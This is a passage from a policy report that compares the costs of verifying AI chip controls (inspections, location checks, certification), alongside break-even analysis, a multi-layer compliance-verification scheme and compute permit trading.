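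Which measure does better can depend on the type of violation alone. If the smugglers had taken 20 chips from every site, inspectors would need only one visit, but the operator of a location system would see perhaps 60 silent chips at each site instead of the usual 40, and might attribute the difference to repairs. If whole sites disappear, inspectors need the 184 visits calculated earlier, while the operator would easily notice 2,000 chips falling silent together.

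A stronger opponent raises the cost of every measure, but by different amounts. Ansari distinguishes between commercial firms, well-funded non-state groups, and nation-states. Ansari also argues that the hardware should be tamper-evident instead of tamper-proof, so that tampering leaves traces an inspector can find. This standard is easier to meet, but it adds the cost of inspections.

Cost comparisons can easily omit how quickly each measure detects a theft of chips. Location checks can run every day, while inspectors who spread their visits over a year may arrive months after the chips were stolen. At 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 10²⁵ operations in one month and 6 × 10²⁵ in six, so two measures that both detect the theft "within a year" can allow very different amounts of computing.

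Huizenga's text for the Chip Security Act calls for "reliable verification" without specifying a detection probability. Commerce would have to choose one before it could say which mechanism was cost-effective.

### One million chips at 500 sites

All prices here are illustrative. Each visit costs $20,000, slightly more than the earlier estimate because of the short notice, so the 184 visits cost $3.68 million a year.

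The cost of the location system has three parts. The central system costs $0.25 million a year, if we take IAPS's 2024 estimate at face value. Fitting the system into the sites' networks costs $6,000 per site, or $3 million in total. Spread over five years at a 7% discount rate, that is $0.73 million a year. Another 25 visits to follow up suspicious readings cost $0.5 million.

For certification, staff at each site spend 20 hours a year matching chips to records and preparing the statement, at $150 an hour.

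| Measure | Calculation | Yearly cost | Chance of catching the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 184 × $20,000 | $3.68 million | 90%, by design |
| Location checks | $0.25 million + $0.73 million + $0.5 million | $1.48 million | Unknown |
| Certification | 500 × 20 × $150 | $1.5 million | Depends on honest signatories |

Location checks look less than half as expensive as inspections, but the two are comparable only if location checks also detect 90% of thefts. The $1.48 million estimate doesn't establish that they do, because the location system costs the same whether it catches nine thefts in ten or five in ten. The cost of inspections rises with the detection target, since a higher target requires more visits.

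Certification has a harder limit, because a bribed operator will sign even when chips have been stolen. Honest firms that count their chips will notice a theft, but even if they noticed every one, certification would detect 90% of thefts only if the signatory took part in no more than one in ten.

### Cost-effectiveness and dominated options

Cost-effectiveness analysis compares the costs of different measures that achieve the same result, without putting a money value on that result. Many people summarize it as a single ratio, such as dollars per percentage point of detection, but the ratio changes with the target.

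| Chance of finding an empty site | Visits | Yearly cost | Cost of each extra percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65 | $1.3 million | $26,000 |
| 90% | 184 | $3.68 million | $60,000 |
| 95% | 225 | $4.5 million | $164,000 |
| 99% | 300 | $6 million | $375,000 |

A government that paid for 50% detection would get the best ratio but miss half the thefts. The last column is more useful because it shows the cost of each further increase in detection, so an official can check whether another measure could provide the same increase for less.

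Combining measures can often reach a detection target that one of them would miss alone. If two measures fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that both miss a theft is the product of their individual chances of missing it. Suppose location checks catch 75% of thefts. Random inspections then need to catch only 60% of the rest to bring the total to 90%, which takes 84 inspections instead of the 184 needed without location checks. The package costs $3.16 million, about half a million dollars less than inspections alone. If location checks catch less than roughly two-thirds of thefts, inspections alone are cheaper.

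An option is dominated if another one costs no more and achieves at least as much. An analyst can drop a dominated option without deciding how much detection is worth. If certification catches half of all thefts and location checks catch three-quarters, certification is dominated, because it also costs slightly more. It is still dominated if random visits are added to it.

| Package with a 90% chance of detection | Yearly cost |
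|---|---|
| Inspections alone (184 visits) | $3.68 million |
| Location checks plus 84 random visits | $3.16 million |
| Certification plus 138 random visits | $4.26 million |
| Certification plus 138 random visits, if four sites in five already do the counting | $3.06 million |

The package in the bottom row is the cheapest. Only the baseline has changed. If 400 of the 500 sites already do the work, certification adds $0.3 million instead of $1.5 million. An analyst should therefore check what firms already do before ruling out any measure. Since Huizenga's text lets Commerce vary the mechanism by region and by party, certification could also be the best choice for large American cloud companies and a poor one for everyone else.

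### What would reverse the ranking

Location checks are $2.2 million a year cheaper than inspections if both reach 90%. A sensitivity test changes one input at a time to find the value at which the two measures cost the same.

| Input | Value in the comparison | Value at which the costs are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a visit | $20,000 | $6,200 |
| Central location system, per year | $0.25 million | $2.45 million |
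| Network changes per site | $6,000 | $24,000 |
| Follow-up visits | 25 | 135 |
| Output lost to location checks | None | 0.044% |

The last row shows that an overhead of only 0.044% cancels the whole advantage over inspections, because it costs $2.2 million a year on a fleet whose computing is worth $5 billion a year. That is less than four hours of each chip's output a year, so an annual firmware update that took every chip out of service for four hours would make inspections cheaper.

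Inspections can also reduce output. If every visit stopped all 2,000 chips at a site for a day, 184 visits would waste $5 million worth of computing, and inspections would be far more expensive again.

The cost of the central system is the least reliable estimate in the comparison. At IAPS's later price of $25,000 a year per landmark server, $2.45 million pays for 98 servers, while published designs range from 39 to 500. The fuller network costed earlier came to $6.1 million a year, which would make inspections clearly cheaper. Location checks are therefore cheaper only if the network is small and raises few alarms.

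Several modest errors can together reverse the ranking. If the central system costs $1.25 million, each site's network changes cost $8,000, inspectors make 50 follow-up visits and the checks use up 0.01% of output, the location system costs $3.73 million, slightly more than inspections. None of these changes would reverse the ranking alone.

The usual way to handle uncertain inputs is to draw thousands of plausible combinations at random and report how often each measure comes out cheapest. The draws need to reflect links between inputs. For example, a network with fewer servers costs less to run but gives less precise readings, which lead to more follow-up visits. Adding up all the lowest values and then all the highest ignores these links and produces a range too wide to be useful. A result such as "location checks were cheaper in 70% of cases" conveys the uncertainty better than a single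 total, provided the input ranges are reasonable.

### The value of a pilot

Running a pilot can be worth more than refining a cost estimate on paper. Suppose officials think there is a 70% chance that location checks will cost $1.48 million as planned, and a 30% chance that they will also reduce the chips' output by 0.2%, which would add another $10 million. The expected cost is $4.5 million, so without further information the officials would choose inspections, which cost $3.68 million.

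If a pilot showed which case was true, they would choose location checks seven times out of ten and inspections otherwise. Their expected cost would fall by $1.5 million a year, to $2.1 million. Over five years at a 7% discount rate, that saving is worth about $6.3 million, which is the most they should pay for a perfectly accurate pilot. A real pilot would be worth less because its result could be wrong and because chips would go unchecked during any delay.

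Lost output and false alarms are fairly easy to measure at ten willing sites. Detection is harder, because willing sites aren't trying to cheat. Baker and colleagues recommend pilots first, then attacks by world-class security testers, and then large-scale manufacturing, so that the few people able to do the later steps don't waste time on designs that have already failed. For the location system, the testers could take a server to another city and try to make its chips appear not to have moved. The share of attempts that the operators caught would be the first real evidence for the 90% figure.

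Carrying out the Chip Security Act could produce some of this evidence. Huizenga's text lets Commerce, after allowing time for repairs, require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. If Commerce recorded how each case ended, it would know the false-alarm rate before it assessed stronger mechanisms in the second year.

### Costs that several measures share

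So far this report has costed each measure separately, but some spending serves more than one. A chip registry, for example, identifies every chip and tracks it from the factory to its destruction. Inspectors need the registry to know which serial numbers to look for, and a location system needs its record of where each chip should be. Ansari thinks a registry is feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make advanced chips in 2023.

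If a registry costs an illustrative $1 million a year, inspections and the registry cost $4.68 million, and location checks and the registry cost $2.48 million. Using both measures with a shared registry costs $6.16 million, rather than the $7.16 million sum of those figures, because the government pays for the registry only once.

When measures share a cost, it is better to cost the whole package and work out how much the total would fall without each measure than to split the shared cost between them. Accountants sometimes split it equally or by use, which can be useful for invoicing but distorts decisions. With an equal split, inspections would appear to cost $4.18 million, although cancelling them would save only $3.68 million.

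Some shared costs cancel out of the comparison. The ten extra Commerce staff in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate would do much the same work under any mechanism. Their pay therefore doesn't affect the ranking, but it matters in deciding whether to have the Act at all.

### The six-layer scheme

Shared costs are larger, and harder to separate, in schemes that check what chips have computed. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues described a scheme that would let rival countries verify rules on large-scale AI. It has four goals:

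- to confirm that declared models and outputs came from the work the developer described
- to confirm that those models have the properties the rules require, such as a particular safety test result
- to account for all the computing at known data centres
- to make sure that nobody has hidden data centres

A "layer" is a set of similar mechanisms that together achieve all four goals. The scheme has six layers: security features inside the chip, network taps between chips, sensors for things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. A complete layer could verify compliance on its own, and each additional layer is a backup in case the others fail.

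Under this definition, mechanisms can't be priced one by one. Signed records from a chip can serve the first three goals, but they don't reveal undeclared data centres. To fill that gap, the verifier might track chips from the factory onwards or use chips that refuse to run forbidden work. Pricing the signed records alone leaves out the fourth goal, so the estimate covers a layer that a determined cheat can avoid by using an undeclared data centre.

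The taps and the sensors would also share a trusted cluster, which both need to analyse the evidence. On the earlier figures, tapping every eight-chip server would cost $12.5 million a year and a trusted cluster of 10,000 chips would cost $50 million. If the sensors cost another $10 million (an invented figure), separate studies would arrive at $62.5 million for the taps and $60 million for the sensors. Adding those totals would give $122.5 million for a package that costs $72.5 million, because the cluster would be counted twice.

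Sharing the cluster saves money but weakens the backup. If each layer has a 70% chance of catching a cheat and they fail independently, together they have a 91% chance. But if there is a 10% chance that the cheat has secretly compromised the cluster, and this defeats both layers, the chance of catching the cheat falls to 82%. A second cluster would remove some of that risk and cost another $50 million a year.

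A whistleblower programme might do it for less. With a 50% chance of exposing the cheat, it would bring the total back to 91%, so it would be the better choice if it cost less than $50 million. Another reason to include one, given by Baker and colleagues, is that tampering with chips or a trusted cluster requires accomplices, any of whom might talk. The programme therefore makes the technical layers harder to defeat, as well as finding violations itself. A study that priced whistleblowing separately would leave out that benefit.

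The 50% is a guess, and the true figure depends on how many people know about the violation. The published papers for GPT-4 and Gemini listed 287 and 1,254 contributors. If each of 287 people had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. With 20 carefully chosen people, the chance would be 18%. A state that expected whistleblowers would keep the group small, which would be easier if AI did more of the engineering.

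### Break-even analysis

Cost-effectiveness analysis can show which measure is cheapest for a given result, but not whether the result is worth the cost. Judging that normally takes an estimate of the benefits, and nobody can measure how much harm a compute rule prevents. Break-even analysis instead calculates how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost, and readers can then judge whether a benefit of that size is plausible.

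The US Treasury used this method for a banking rule that resembles the customer checks proposed for cloud companies. In August 2014, its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) proposed requiring banks, brokers and similar firms to identify anyone who owned at least a quarter of a corporate customer, and one person who controlled it. The aim was to stop criminals from hiding behind companies.

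Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Responds to Industry Concerns About Cost of Proposed Customer Due Diligence* (2016) reports that many commenters said the proposed customer due diligence rule had "substantially underestimated" the cost. The Treasury conceded that the cost might exceed $100 million a year and therefore had to do a full economic assessment. According to *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2016), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the final rule raised the estimated time for each institution to write and maintain its new procedures from one hour to 56.

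| | Preliminary assessment, 2015 | Final rule, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| First-year cost | $95 million to $220 million | $370 million to $520 million |
| Cost over ten years, at a 7% discount rate | $0.7 billion to $1.5 billion | $1.15 billion to $2.15 billion |
| Cut in criminal proceeds needed to break even | 0.57% | 0.16% to 0.6% |

The estimated first-year cost rose so much mainly because the preliminary assessment had counted the time employees spent in training but not the time needed to design it. The industry's complaint was justified, at least on this point. Omitting a single task can change an estimate more than disagreements over wages do.

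One large cost, upgrading institutions' computer systems, remained unknown. In telephone interviews that FinCEN (2015) reported, a large bank expected to spend about $20 million on upgrades, a medium-sized bank $3 million to $5 million, and a small credit union $50,000 to $70,000. Because three answers couldn't represent nearly 29,000 institutions, the Treasury assumed a total upgrade cost of $10 billion, which it considered implausibly high, and added its highest estimate of the other costs, about $1.5 billion.

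On the benefit side, the Treasury started from its estimate that financial crime in the United States brings in $300 billion a year. It took out drug sales, since buyers pay for drugs willingly, and calculated that the rule would cover its cost if it reduced the remaining proceeds by 0.57% each year, or about $1.4 billion in 2016. The Treasury thought the rule would easily achieve this.

Deliberately assuming a high cost was a good way to handle not knowing the real one. If a measure still looks worthwhile at an implausibly high cost, the exact figure doesn't affect the decision. But a measure that fails this test might still be worthwhile at its real cost. If the rule had needed a 40% cut in crime to justify a cost of $10 billion, the Treasury would have had to find out what the upgrades really cost.

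The assessment also compared the rule with an alternative that set the ownership threshold at 50% instead of 25%, so that banks would have had to identify at most three people per customer. They would still have needed the new software, training and controls, so the Treasury expected limited savings in return for much less information. The same can happen with compute. A data centre has to change its network to allow location checks whether it checks half of its chips or all of them, so checking half costs nearly as much.

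### Objections to break-even analysis

ABA Banking Journal's *ABA Questions FinCEN Analysis of Due Diligence Rule* (2016) reported that the American Bankers Association complained that the Treasury's analysis left out the time banks spend testing and adjusting software they buy, and exaggerated the benefits. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2016) called the final cost-benefit analysis "questionable".

The objection about software is weaker than it looks, because the $10 billion allowance probably had room for testing. The objection about benefits is more serious. Critics said that criminals would lie on the form or hire somebody to sign it. The Treasury replied in *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (Federal Register, 2016) that a false form would help prosecutors prove intent, and that investigators could question even a hired signatory. Both replies are reasonable,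 but neither shows that crime would fall by 0.6%, or by any amount. Break-even analysis misleads people mainly because a small percentage of a huge total sounds easy to achieve.

The Treasury's benefit figure also included money that a strict economic account would leave out. The money that a fraudster takes from a pensioner is a transfer, like a fine. The Treasury knew this but followed researchers' common practice of ignoring the criminal's gain. If only a fifth of the proceeds were real losses to society (a share invented for illustration), the final rule's upper threshold would be 3% instead of 0.6%. However, the Treasury left out victims' time and distress, which are real losses, and including them would lower the threshold.

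Part of the cost turned out to be avoidable. In February 2026 FinCEN stopped requiring banks to identify a company's owners again each time the company opened another account, and said this wouldn't weaken the system's basic protections. The break-even analysis had not revealed this saving, because a rule can pass that test as a whole even if some of its parts cost more than they are worth.

The same calculation works for compute, with risk in place of crime:

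*break-even loss = yearly cost ÷ cut in yearly risk*

Suppose a measure costs $50 million a year, about the cost of a 1% overhead on the illustrative fleet, and reduces the yearly risk of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It breaks even if the disaster would cause $50 billion in losses.

| Cut in yearly risk | Loss at which $50 million a year breaks even |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $5 billion |
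| 0.1 percentage points | $50 billion |
| 0.01 percentage points | $500 billion |
| 0.001 percentage points | $5 trillion |

The figure of 0.1 percentage points is invented, and no record of events could confirm it, because a fall in risk from 1% a year to 0.9% would mean a disaster every 111 years on average instead of every 100. Break-even analysis doesn't solve this problem, but it makes the guess explicit. Two officials who disagree about the risk can use the table to see whether their disagreement affects the decision. If one expects a cut of 0.1 points and the other 0.01, and both expect a loss of over $500 billion, it doesn't.

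The method is less useful when the feared loss is almost unlimited. If the disaster would cost $100 trillion, a $50 million measure needs to prevent it only once in two million years to justify its cost, so almost any proposal passes. Cost-effectiveness is then the more useful test, because it compares measures without requiring a value for the disaster. An official who can't say what 90% detection is worth can still choose a measure that achieves it for $3.2 million over one that costs $3.7 million.

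Another objection is that many benefits have no price. Huizenga's text, for example, requires Commerce to consider better compliance, more deterrence and better management of companies' worldwide chip stocks. Supporters can fairly reply that leaving out such benefits makes the test harder to pass, so a measure that still passes is probably worth having.

But that argument works only if it includes all the costs. In the earlier example, distrust that reduced lawful chip sales by 1% cost chipmakers $250 million a year. Adding that to the $50 million raises the break-even loss from $50 billion to $300 billion. An analyst who lists unpriced benefits should therefore list unpriced costs next to them.

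Break-even analysis is more informative when applied to the last increase in a measure's strictness instead of the whole measure, because a government might find inspections with a 90% detection probability worthwhile but decline to pay for raising it to 99%. That increase costs an extra $2.3 million a year. If there is a 10% chance each year that somebody attempts the violation, and detection prevents the harm, the extra visits reduce the yearly risk by 0.9 percentage points, so they break even if the harm would be a loss of about $260 million.

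### Paying more for a measure that is ready

Some of the measures aren't ready to use, although the comparison has assumed that a government could start any of them tomorrow. Ansari considers physical inspection deployable now, but location checks by software only a near-term option. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that access to a building can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. It estimates that a small secure processor attached to existing AI chips could be ready to install after less than two years of design and testing, but that most other approaches need years of research.

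If location checks take 18 months to prepare (an illustrative delay), the government has three plans for the next five years.

| Plan | Five-year cost, undiscounted | Months without checks |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect throughout | $18.4 million | 0 |
| Wait, then use location checks | $5.2 million | 18 |
| Inspect for 18 months, then use location checks | $10.7 million | 0 |

If location checks reach 90%, the plan that switches to them dominates inspecting throughout. The remaining choice is whether to spend $5.5 million on inspections to cover the first 18 months. That is worthwhile if inspections prevent at least $3.7 million of harm a year. Counting only the chips' price, at an illustrative $40,000 each, they would have to prevent the smuggling of 92 chips a year, which is a low threshold given the earlier estimates of smuggling.

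Another advantage of inspections while the technology is uncertain is that a government can stop them. If location checks arrive early, it can move the inspectors to other work, whereas it can't recover money spent on a new chip design that turns out to have a flaw. Inspections do take time to start, because Commerce has to hire and train people and other countries have to let them in.

The length of the delay is disputed. The sponsors of the Chip Security Act said in May 2025 that the technology already existed, according to Newsroom America, but the chipmakers' association disagrees. A shorter delay reduces the total cost of inspections in the meantime. But whether the delay is six months or three years, the inspections are worth having if they prevent more than $3.7 million of harm a year.

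### Permit trading

Some researchers would use a market to find the cheapest option. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes that a regulator cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs and issue tradable permits for it. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same amount of compute.

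Trading lowers the cost of a cap when developers value compute differently. Suppose two developers must give up 100 units of compute between them, and each unit is worth $1 million to one and $3 million to the other. If each gives up 50, they lose $200 million of value. If they can trade, the developer that values compute less gives up all 100, and the loss falls to $100 million. The other developer might pay it $2 million a unit for the 50 permits it needs, but that $100 million payment is a transfer between them and doesn't add to the economic cost.

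*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a proposal by Larsen and colleagues that goes further. Countries would cap the total production of compute and robots, auction permits and share the revenue among citizens. Companies would have to buy the permits before they built anything, so the charge would be harder to avoid than a tax on equipment they already own. The revenue is also a transfer, so the cost of the scheme is the output of the computers and robots that would have been built without the cap.

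A market in permits minimizes the cost of reducing computing, but not the cost of monitoring it. The regulator still has to detect undeclared runs, and a high permit price makes hiding them more profitable. If a permit costs $2 million and inspectors catch 90% of cheats, the fine for each hidden unit has to exceed about $2.2 million to make cheating unprofitable. If they catch only half, it has to exceed $4 million. Christoph relies on random audits and rising penalties to deter cheating, so the cost of the permit scheme should include the audits.

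Christoph cites the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005, as a precedent. Regulators issued too many permits and the price collapsed, but they later tightened the cap, and emissions covered by the scheme have since fallen by about 47%. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, so the figure doesn't measure what trading achieved. A compute market would have far fewer traders. If five developers held most of the permits, one could keep a rival from training by buying more permits than it needed, and the permits would no longer go to whoever could make the best use of them.
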